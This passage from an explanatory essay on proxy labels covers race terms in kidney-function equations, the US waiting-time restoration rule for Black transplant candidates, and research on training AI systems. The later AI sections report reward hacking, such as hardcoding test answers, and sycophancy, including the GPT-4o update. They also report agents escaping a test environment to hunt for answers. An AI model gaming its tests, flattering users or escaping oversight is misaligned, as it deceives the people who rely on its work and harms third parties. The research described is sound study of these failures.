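This calculation is a useful correction to studies that report only accuracy, but it doesn't apply to every decision. People near the diabetes threshold have little to gain or lose because the threshold is where benefits equal drawbacks. But when a hospital has too few places, the number of places sets the cutoff, and a patient just below it may lose a great deal. The calculation also needs a label that measures illness properly. Coots and colleagues describe their measure of benefit as illustrative and leave open how to count harms such as stigma.

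### Objections to race terms

Some opponents would reject a race term even if it improved decisions, because they think it encourages doctors to treat race as biological. It would be easy to give up a gain of 0.2% for that reason, but harder to accept a large error in fracture risk.

The public seems less opposed. Adibi and Sadatsafavi describe a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries in which 75% were comfortable with race or ethnicity in a clinical calculator, and only 13% agreed that doctors should never use it in decisions. Fewer (47%) were comfortable with postcodes, which PREVENT can use to measure deprivation. But depending on the algorithm, 22% to 43% did not see themselves in the racial categories offered, so many people who accept the use of race may still get the wrong adjustment.

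Abdalla and colleagues argue that bias from past data persists after race is removed from a model. They consider models that use race-corrected measurements, include race directly, infer it from other inputs, or have a separate version for each race, and find that the obvious fix fails in each case. Their argument relies on standardised scenarios, so it shows how removing race can fail but not how often it does.

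Suppose a hospital trains a model on records from 2015 and deletes the race column. The stored estimates of kidney function (eGFR) for Black patients would still include the race multiplier. The hospital could recalculate those values with the new equation, but the records would still reflect any referrals that doctors delayed because of the original values.

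## What happened to transplant patients after the kidney equation changed

In the United States, the old kidney equation delayed some Black patients' access to a transplant, and switching to a new equation did not undo those delays. In 2023, the national transplant network told hospitals to give these patients back the time they had lost.

### How waiting time sets priority

Kidneys from deceased donors are scarce. The network, formally the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), ranks candidates partly on biological factors but largely by how long they have waited. Poff (2022), in *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate*, explains that an adult's waiting time starts on the earliest of these dates:

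- the day the patient joins the list, if their eGFR is already 20 or below
- the day their eGFR falls to 20, if that happens after they join
- the day they began regular dialysis, even if they had not yet joined.

Suppose a Black woman's eGFR falls by 3 ml/min a year and, without the race term, reaches 20 in January 2018. The race term multiplies it by 1.159, so her reported eGFR is still 23.2 and does not reach 20 until about December. If she is on the list throughout, this delays the start of her waiting time by 11 months. She may lose more time if her doctor sees the higher number and puts off referring her. If nobody refers her until she starts dialysis in January 2022, her waiting time begins only then. These delays matter because the average wait for a kidney is three to five years.

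### Giving the time back

In July 2022 the network banned race terms from the estimates used for listing. Hospitals may use any equation that omits race, not only the 2021 one. The ban did not restore waiting time that candidates had already lost, so the network's board unanimously approved a rule that December to restore it, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*. From January 2023, hospitals had a year to search the records of every Black candidate on their lists and apply for any time owed. They must still do this for new candidates.

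A candidate qualifies if an old test gave an eGFR above 20 with the race term and 20 or below without it. A change from 22 to 19 counts, but a change from 14 to 11 does not, because the patient already met the cutoff with the race term. The network then moves the start of the candidate's waiting time back to the date of the test, even if the candidate had not yet joined the list. In the example, a test from January 2018 would give the woman who started dialysis in 2022 four more years of waiting time.

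This is more time than she lost to the race term alone. The other three years or so depend on the assumption that her doctor would have referred her promptly if her estimate had been lower. A White patient with the same history would still have waiting time only from 2022. Some members of the committees that wrote the rule objected that late referral affects patients of every race, and they wanted to exclude people who had qualified through dialysis. Others replied that an inflated estimate could itself cause a late referral, and their view prevailed. Either choice involves a guess, because nobody can know when the woman's doctor would have referred her.

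The rule also accepts laboratory reports that print the old equation's results with and without the multiplier. Black candidates can therefore be credited with waiting time from the point at which White patients qualified under the old equation, which is slightly earlier than the 2021 equation would allow.

### Transplants before and after the rule

In March 2026 a team led by Rohan Khazanchi published a national study of the rule in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. It covered January 2022 to June 2025 and included 181,314 adults on the active waiting list, 56,344 of them Black. According to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026), 21,119 candidates received 51,061 years of waiting time. The median gain was 1.7 years, a quarter of these candidates gained 3 years or more, and one gained 21.2 years.

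The team used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend to the transplant rate before a change and another to the rate after it, then estimates the jump between them. The table gives the results with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Black candidates | All other candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Jump when the rule took effect, in transplants per 1,000 listings | +5.3 (3.5 to 7.0) | −0.6 (−1.8 to 0.7) |
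| Trend afterwards, per 1,000 listings per month | −0.10 (−0.17 to −0.03) | −0.10 (−0.15 to −0.05) |

The rate of transplants from deceased donors rose among Black candidates, both those on dialysis and those not yet on it. The rate from living donors did not change significantly. This difference supports the view that the restored waiting time caused the increase. Waiting time matters little for transplants from living donors, who usually give a kidney to a particular person. A general improvement in Black patients' care would probably have increased both kinds of transplant.

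The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that 7,484 of the candidates who got waiting time back received a kidney during the study. Many of them would have received one anyway, so the number of extra transplants is smaller.

L. Ebony Boulware, a co-author of the review of race in kidney estimation by Mohottige and colleagues, wrote in a commentary that the findings suggest no harm to patients of other races. The results do not rule out such harm. Candidates of other races outnumbered Black candidates by about 2.2 to 1. If every extra transplant for a Black candidate had used a kidney that would otherwise have gone to a candidate of another race, the rate for those other candidates would have fallen by roughly 2.4 per 1,000 listings. The confidence interval excludes a fall that large but includes one of 1.8, which would mean that about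 three quarters of the extra kidneys would otherwise have gone to other candidates. Restoring waiting time to one candidate also moves others down the list, even if the total number of transplants is growing.

In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, the kidney specialist Pranav Garimella suggests that the gains levelled off because the rule restored waiting time that Black candidates had lost, which can happen only once. He may eventually prove right, but the rate later fell as fast among other candidates, who had no lost time to regain, so the decline up to June 2025 probably had a cause common to both groups.

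### Patients without old records

Khazanchi was surprised that fewer than one in three Black candidates received any waiting time, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. The share depends on whom one counts, since the 21,119 who received time are 37% of the 56,344 Black candidates on the active list. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients* (Glasgow, 2026) describes a separate study, led by Jesse Schold at the University of Colorado, in which 32% of Black candidates' listings received time in the year after the rule began.

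These are shares of all Black candidates, including those the old equation had not delayed. Nobody knows the national share of eligible patients who received waiting-time credit, because the network asked hospitals only to confirm that they had completed the search. The committees considered requiring hospitals to list who was eligible and who was not, but dropped the idea because it would have needed another round of public comment.

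The most detailed figures come from a transplant centre in Chicago. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 109 of its 274 Black candidates (40%) regained waiting time. The hospital could find no qualifying test for another 104, and the remaining 61 had died, left the list or received a transplant before staff reviewed their cases. The paper calls all 274 candidates eligible, but some of the 104 may never have had a qualifying test. At two other hospitals, the shares who regained time were 26% and 54%.

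Khazanchi and Schold explain the gaps similarly. Some patients learn they have kidney disease only when their kidneys fail, so they have no earlier test. Others were tested years ago in a different health system, and some hospitals were better able to find those results. Schold adds that people with better access to care probably had more tests on record.

The rule therefore shares a weakness with the hospital algorithm that predicted cost. It uses medical records to measure a patient's lost time, and patients who received the least care are likely to have the fewest records. The Chicago study did not find the expected pattern, since patients who got time back and those who did not were similar in insurance, education and neighbourhood deprivation. But the study was small, and everyone in it had already reached a transplant list.

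*Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) describes stricter requirements that one of the committees proposed in June 2025. Hospitals would have to write down which sources they search and tell every candidate the result. They would also have to document how they confirm a candidate's race, because the rule meant to undo the race term still limits restored waiting time to candidates registered as Black.

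Schold's study, like Khazanchi's, found that restored time led to more transplants, but it compared candidates who received time with those who did not. Candidates who received time had a higher rate of deceased-donor transplants. They also tended to be older, female and heavier, and may have had better medical care, which could have affected the comparison. Khazanchi's team avoided this problem by comparing all Black candidates before and after the rule, whether or not they received time.

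### Other changes in the same period

A comparison over time has a different weakness, which is that other things may have changed too. Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, partly addressed this by comparing Black candidates with similar candidates of other races. The study used data on 166,099 people, from 14 months before the rule to 14 months after it. The deceased-donor transplant rate rose only among the Black candidates. Deaths on the waiting list were declining, with no apparent difference between the groups after the rule.

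The ban on race terms began only six months before hospitals started restoring waiting time, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. Li (2024), in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, compared outcomes before and after the ban. The table shows each group's chance of a deceased-donor transplant within a year of listing, for people listed in the year before or the year after the ban. It also shows deaths on the waiting list in the two years before and the two years after the ban.

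| Group | Transplant within a year | Deaths per 100 patient-years |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 23.7% → 26.9% | 5.14 → 4.27 |
| White | 20.6% → 21.8% | 6.35 → 5.17 |
| Hispanic | 23.0% → 23.9% | 5.81 → 4.14 |
| Asian | 18.0% → 21.3% | 5.01 → 4.47 |

The chance of a transplant rose as much for Asian patients as for Black patients, although neither rule was meant to help Asian patients. Deaths fell in every group. The share of new Black candidates who qualified through dialysis fell from 63% to 52%, while more of them qualified through a blood or urine test. This shift is a more specific sign that the rules worked.

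Hospitals restored waiting time gradually, which also complicates the estimate of 5.3 extra transplants. Howell (2023), in *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, counted 6,103 completed applications in the first six months, well under a third of the eventual total. The transplant rate should therefore have climbed over that year rather than jumped in January, so the size of the estimated jump is less certain than its direction.

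None of these studies tests the accuracy of either equation. Because waiting time sets priority, crediting any group with extra years of waiting would raise its transplant rate, even if hospitals chose the patients at random. The Philadelphia Inquirer writes that the old test made Black patients' kidneys appear healthier than they were, but only comparisons with measured GFR can test that claim.

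### Equal waiting time and accurate estimates

If the aim is to give patients an equal chance of a transplant before their kidneys fail, the most accurate equation may not be the best one. Elaine Ku and colleagues (2022) studied how long patients in the CRIC cohort took to go from an eGFR of 20 to kidney failure. This is the longest they could have spent on the transplant waiting list before needing dialysis or a transplant.

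*For Black Patients, Nixing 'Race Adjustment' May Improve Kidney Transplant Odds* (Leigh, 2022) reports that with the race-free creatinine equation, the average was 23 months for Black patients and 22 for White patients. With the equation that also uses cystatin C, it was 21 months for Black patients and 26 for White patients. Neither racial difference was statistically significant on its own, but the change between equations was (ratio 1.31, 95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.62), according to HealthDay's *Race-Free Creatinine Equation May Cut Disparity in Kidney Wait Time*. Ku concluded that the creatinine equation might equalise waiting time the most, though other cohorts would need to confirm this.

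The equation with cystatin C is more accurate than the creatinine equation. A likely explanation is that two differences offset each other. The creatinine equation underestimates Black patients' kidney function, so they qualify at an earlier stage of disease, and other research suggests that their disease then progresses faster. With a more accurate estimate, they qualify later, but their disease still progresses faster.

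Joining the waitlist early does not equalise outcomes. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Outcomes following Preemptive Kidney Transplant Waitlisting* (2025) followed 98,863 people who joined the list before starting dialysis. Among those listed from 2018 to 2020, Black patients received a deceased donor's kidney before dialysis about as often as White patients did, but their rate of living-donor transplants was 69% lower. They were also more likely to start dialysis. Faster disease progression and a shortage of living donors may both contribute, and no change to waiting time would fix the donor shortage.

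### Listing patients by their risk of kidney failure

An earlier study by Ku suggested that listing Black patients at a slightly higher level of kidney function might make access more equal, but that would bring race back into the rules. Jennifer Bragg-Gresham of the University of Michigan and her colleagues have proposed using a patient's risk of kidney failure within two years instead. They calculate this risk with the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, which combines age, sex, eGFR and the amount of the protein albumin in the urine.

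The 2021 equation changed how doctors estimate filtration, but patients still qualified based on filtration. The proposal changes that target. A 45-year-old man with an eGFR of 24 and high urine albumin may develop kidney failure much sooner than a 78-year-old with a stable eGFR of 19 and very little albumin. Under the current rule, only the older patient gains waiting time, and this would be true even if filtration were measured perfectly.

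*Study Reveals a Potentially Better Way to Optimize the Timing* (American Society of Nephrology, 2025) describes findings presented at a conference in November 2025. The researchers identified 10,368 US veterans who in 2022 had an eGFR of 20 or below, a two-year risk of kidney failure of at least 25%, or both. Of these, 60% met both criteria, 20% only the eGFR criterion and 20% only the risk criterion. The veterans who qualified only by eGFR averaged 71 years old, and those who qualified only by risk averaged 53. Selecting by risk would put more Black, Hispanic and Asian patients on the transplant waiting list, without using race as an input. In records from 2006 to 2019, patients who met the risk criterion had more kidney failure and fewer deaths than those who met only the eGFR criterion.

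That last result is partly due to the equation itself, which predicts kidney failure and gives younger people higher scores. Still, it suggests that the current rule gives waiting time to many older patients who will die before they need a new kidney. The study did not test whether listing by risk leads to better outcomes. Listing by risk would also select more men, and because most veterans are men, the effect on women needs to be checked in other populations.

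Stewart, Kalra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use of the kidney failure risk equation* that the equation ignores the chance that a patient will die before their kidneys fail, which matters most in older people. It performed fairly well in *Planning of kidney replacement therapy in advanced CKD using the KFRE formula*, a study of 503 Spanish patients with an eGFR below 20. When the researchers counted deaths separately, the equation still ranked patients well, with an AUC of 0.82 (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), though it slightly underestimated their risk.

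The label in that study was the start of dialysis or a transplant, which depends partly on when doctors decide to treat. A high risk of kidney failure also doesn't necessarily mean that a patient will benefit greatly from a transplant, just as care management programmes don't always help the neediest patients most.

Bragg-Gresham describes the proposal as expanding the current criterion, so patients might qualify by either eGFR or risk. In that case, nobody would lose eligibility, but older patients who qualify only by eGFR would compete with more people for the same number of kidneys.

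## Experiments and incidents in training AI systems

AI developers also have to train their systems on recorded proxies for what they want. For a chatbot, the proxy is often a person's choice between two answers. Several well-known failures since 2021 came from such proxies. Others came from gaps in the training data, which more varied data could fix.

### How developers train a language model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then adjust its behaviour with further training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages of this training. In the first, the model learns from example answers written by people or other models. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to prompts, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

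People cannot rate every answer a model produces in training, so developers collect a limited number of judgements and fit a reward model to them. Raters typically see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and developers fit the scores so that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

matches the recorded choices as closely as possible. If A scores one point more than B, the model expects raters to choose A about 73% of the time. The target is a good answer, and the label is the rater's choice. As with clinical models, the scores can be wrong because there were too few choices to learn from or because the choices themselves were off target.

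Some tasks need no raters. When a language model writes a program, developers can run automatic tests and reward the model if the program passes. Passing the tests is still a proxy label, because the target is a program that works.

### A correct reward with too little variety

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained small neural networks to play simple video games. In one, CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10 and nothing else gave any, so the reward matched the target exactly. But during training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

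When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the trained agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still dodged obstacles well but seemed to be pursuing a different goal, roughly "move right". The researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

Software generated the training levels with many different layouts, and a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), used 100,000 of them. But no level trained the agent to go for the coin rather than the right-hand wall. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it, and more randomisation helped further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere.

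Neither of these training sets matched the test levels, where every coin was placed at random. They worked because they included some levels in which an agent could run right without getting the coin. A representative sample might not include any such levels. If players only met levels with the coin at the end, a representative sample would teach an agent to run right, and nobody would notice the error until the levels changed.

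The two per cent figure does not hold for every task. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, then let the cheese appear in a growing region around that corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. This is hard to call a mistake, since nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered. Training on more mazes would help only if the designers had decided which of the two they wanted the agent to follow and rewarded it for doing so.

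The follow-up study also shows how a score can make an agent look more successful than it is. The standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent that the researchers used to estimate how often a player picks up the coin in passing. They thought the small difference might come from the standard agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

### Correct labels in limited numbers

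Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how many comparisons a reward model needs and what happens when developers rely on it too heavily. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human raters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained much smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these pairs, optimised a language model's answers against the small models, and checked the results with the gold model.

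The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger n means stronger optimisation. The researchers measured how far this moved the answers from the original model's with the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

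or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

R(d) = d × (α − β × d),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gold score starts at zero, rises to a peak at d = α/(2β), and then falls. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with a slightly different formula. The small model's own score went on rising while the gold score fell.

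Random error in the small reward model cannot explain the fall. Suppose its score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Answers it scores 2 points above average then have gold scores 1 point above average, on average, and those it scores 4 points above have gold scores 2 points above. Stronger optimisation would therefore still raise the gold score, by half as much as it appears to. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model might learn to reward length. Optimisation would then produce answers so long that the extra length no longer improved them.

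With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced the harm from over-optimisation. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, but training on four times as many distinct comparisons improved it substantially.

However, the labels in this experiment were correct by construction, because the researchers defined the gold model's score as the truth. With no label gap, the experiment measured only estimation error. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch between labels and what people want would be another source of over-optimisation, which their design does not capture.

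Those experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They also proved a limit for a simplified case, in which the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

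σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit without more data.

In the experiments, the best achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well, but in either case the returns diminish quickly. If gains were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase the gain by about 40%, and doubling it would take about 130 billion comparisons.

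Aouad and colleagues also tested noisy labels by adding random errors to about a third of the comparisons, more often when the two answers were close in quality. The same pattern held, though less tightly. This fits the earlier result that random label errors increase the amount of data a model needs but do not move it away from the target. The experiment did not include errors that consistently favour one kind of answer.

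### Raters who prefer agreement

Human raters do make errors of that kind. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that sycophancy was common in the assistants of the time. In its experiments, sycophancy mostly meant giving answers that matched a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answer.

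To find out whether raters had encouraged this, they analysed 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. They used GPT-4 to describe each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and then predicted the rater's choice from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

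A more direct test used 266 common misconceptions. For each one, it compared an answer that convincingly agreed with the user to one that corrected the user and explained why. Each agreeable answer was the best of 4,096 attempts, which made the test demanding. The reward model used to train Claude 2 usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeable answer higher 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, the agreeable answer scored higher 95% of the time.

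Human raters also usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was hard. As far as anyone knew, they did not hold the misconceptions, but they had no internet access to check facts. Sharma and colleagues note that if people preferred truthful answers, developers could improve the reward model simply by collecting more feedback. But when raters cannot tell a fact from a plausible falsehood, more feedback of the same kind would only make the reward model reproduce their mistakes more precisely.

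The researchers then tested how much a better scorer would help. They generated 4,096 answers to each misconception with a model instructed to be sycophantic, and used a scorer to pick the best one. For the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An ideal scorer that always ranked truthful answers highest picked a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, presumably because some sets contained no truthful answer. Both scorers chose from the same answers, so the difference came entirely from the scoring.

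Sycophancy has causes other than raters. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning increased some forms of sycophancy, while best-of-n sampling against the same reward model reduced others. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophancy can also arise from neutral preference data, depending on which model generates the answers.

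Newer work has also weakened the case against raters. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user is often right. They separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones in three datasets of human comparisons, including the one from Anthropic. Raters preferred more agreeable answers on average, but the preference was weak and often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

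The same study includes an experiment that changed only the labels, much like the hospital audit's comparison of three models trained on the same patients. An AI judge scored the answers, and the researchers varied its instructions. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, they used a language model to help write one rubric that rewarded the value and another that rewarded its opposite. They then trained copies of one small language model on the same 30,823 prompts.

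After 1,000 training steps, every model trained to show one of these values agreed inappropriately more often than its counterpart, with average rates of 39.9% and 36.9%. The gap grew steadily, from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 3.0 after 1,000. None of the instructions for writing the rubrics mentioned sycophancy, but the one for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

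A gap of 3 points is small, and the researchers chose the values because they seemed likely to produce one. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions. Still, the experiment shows that a label can move a model away from its intended target even when the prompts stay the same, and that further training can make the problem worse.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

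OpenAI later said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

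These ratings came from ChatGPT's own users. Users who click a thumbs-up may differ from those who don't, but they probably represented ChatGPT's users better than any panel of paid raters would have. The target was whether an answer helped the user, but the label recorded whether the user liked it at the time.

OpenAI's checks had a weakness similar to that of an audit that compares cost predictions with actual costs. Before the launch, the company gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. OpenAI's other automated tests also looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

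This is OpenAI's early explanation of its own mistake. The update combined several changes, including new uses of memory and fresher data, and OpenAI gave no results for a version without the thumbs-up signal, so it is unclear how much of the problem the signal caused.

OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. Sycophancy remains a problem across the industry. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models from several companies and found rates of inappropriate agreement from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised the rate in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The profiles and questions were synthetic, so these figures do not estimate how often real users get such answers.

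### Whose preferences count

For some questions, the choice of raters matters a great deal. Suppose a chatbot can answer questions about grief frankly or gently, and both ways are equally accurate. Suppose also that 80% of group A and 30% of group B prefer the frank answer. If 90% of the raters come from group A and the rest from group B, 75% of the raters will choose the frank answer, and the reward model will favour it. But if group A makes up only 30% of the population, just 45% of people prefer the frank answer. This is ordinary sampling bias, which a representative panel would correct.

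*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) introduced a collection of ratings for studying such disagreements. It recruited 1,500 people and focused on value-laden and controversial subjects. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), which builds on it, participants came from 75 countries, wrote their own prompts and rated answers from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can see how the results would change with a different mix of people.

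PRISM includes samples of 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. A sample of that size can estimate what the average person prefers to within about 6 percentage points, but a group that makes up 5% of the country would supply only about 15 people. The wider sample consists of English-speaking crowdworkers, so it is diverse but not representative of the 75 countries.

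The datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared also suggest that the choice of raters matters. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Raters | All comparisons | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers imagining themselves as the user | +10.6 | +3.4 |
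| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Community Alignment raters slightly preferred less agreeable answers when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid, whereas Chatbot Arena users strongly preferred more agreeable ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that representative groups of raters may do more to discourage inappropriate agreement.

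They may be right, but the datasets differ in their questions, answers and rating instructions as well as in their raters. Someone voting in Chatbot Arena might pick the answer they like, while a Community Alignment annotator may think more about values. A fair test would have both groups judge the same answers under the same instructions. The researchers also did not train any models on the three datasets, so it is unknown how much the differences would affect a finished chatbot.

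A representative panel is less useful when the question has a correct answer that most people don't know. A census-matched panel would share the public's misconceptions. A few specialists with time to check the facts would probably supply better labels, even though they wouldn't represent the public. Even on questions of values, a majority preference may not suit everyone. OpenAI acknowledged after the GPT-4o episode that one default personality cannot suit hundreds of millions of users.

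### Passing tests without doing the task

Flattery does not affect automatic tests, but these tests have other gaps. Suppose a developer asks an AI agent for a list-sorting program and tests it on three lists. The agent could engage in reward hacking by writing a program that recognises those three lists and returns stored answers. The program would pass every test but could not sort any other list.

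More data can help with this fault, because the three lists are a small sample of what users might want to sort, and a hundred hidden lists would expose the trick. But if the agent can find the answers or change the tests, more tests of the same kind won't help much.

NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed records of earlier evaluations, including a well-known set of coding tasks, and found that some AI agents had solved tasks with information the designers had not meant them to have. NIST calls this solution contamination. Human reviewers confirmed each reported case, but the agency warns that its search may have missed others.

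The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covered 20 models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Two of Google's newer models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives more results, including 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

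The highest of these rates is almost 80 times the lowest, so training on tests does not inevitably lead to frequent cheating. The figures do not show how some developers reduced it, and they apply to Gray Swan's scenarios, which may encourage cheating more than everyday work does.

Cheating may also spread to other behaviour. InternetUA mentions August 2026 research by Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. It also describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. InternetUA says they were looking for the evaluation's answers.

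### Prediction and optimisation

The main difference between these systems and the clinical equations is that an equation only predicts. Calculating a patient's eGFR does not change the creatinine in their blood. If researchers test the equation on patients like those it will be used on, they can expect its errors in ordinary use to be about the same size.

If a hospital trained an AI agent to give treatment advice and rewarded it for raising patients' eGFR, the agent could earn the reward by protecting their kidneys. It could also raise eGFR by lowering their creatinine without helping their kidneys, such as by taking them off trimethoprim or letting them lose muscle. A higher eGFR usually goes with healthier kidneys in hospital records, but training would reward any advice that raised the number, even if eGFR then stopped being a reliable sign of kidney health.

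Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this idea into a definition of reward hacking. They start from a base policy, meaning an existing way of choosing actions, such as ordinary human driving or a language model's behaviour before reinforcement learning. A reward is a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

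J(optimised policy, true reward) < J(base policy, true reward),

where J is the average reward over time, with later rewards counting for less.

The definition covers fewer cases than target misspecification does. It excludes rewards that were never related to the target and systems that improve on the base policy by less than they could have. For example, a model trained on a poor label can do harm by choosing the wrong patients and still be better than what came before it.

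One of the researchers' examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, a higher average speed goes with a shorter commute. But when the researchers trained the cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway moved faster, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

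People hardly ever park on an on-ramp, so more records of ordinary driving would have confirmed that speed was a good proxy and left the problem hidden. A sample can represent only the behaviour that produced it, and training changes that behaviour. Adding scenes of blocked ramps would not have been enough either, because average speed would still have given those scenes a high score. In CoinRun, where varied levels were added, the reward was correct wherever the coin was.

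The table shows the true reward in four of the researchers' tests. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands. The fourth column gives the best result from several methods that penalise the agent for moving too far from the base policy.

| Test | Base policy | Optimised for the proxy | Optimised with a penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
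| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |

Optimising the proxy without constraints gave worse results than doing nothing in all four tests. In the insulin test, the proxy put saving money on insulin ahead of the patient's health, much as the hospital's cost label had used money in place of health. Training on the true reward gave the best result in the first three tests.

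The penalty works because the proxy is most reliable near the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, if gains are measured in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)),

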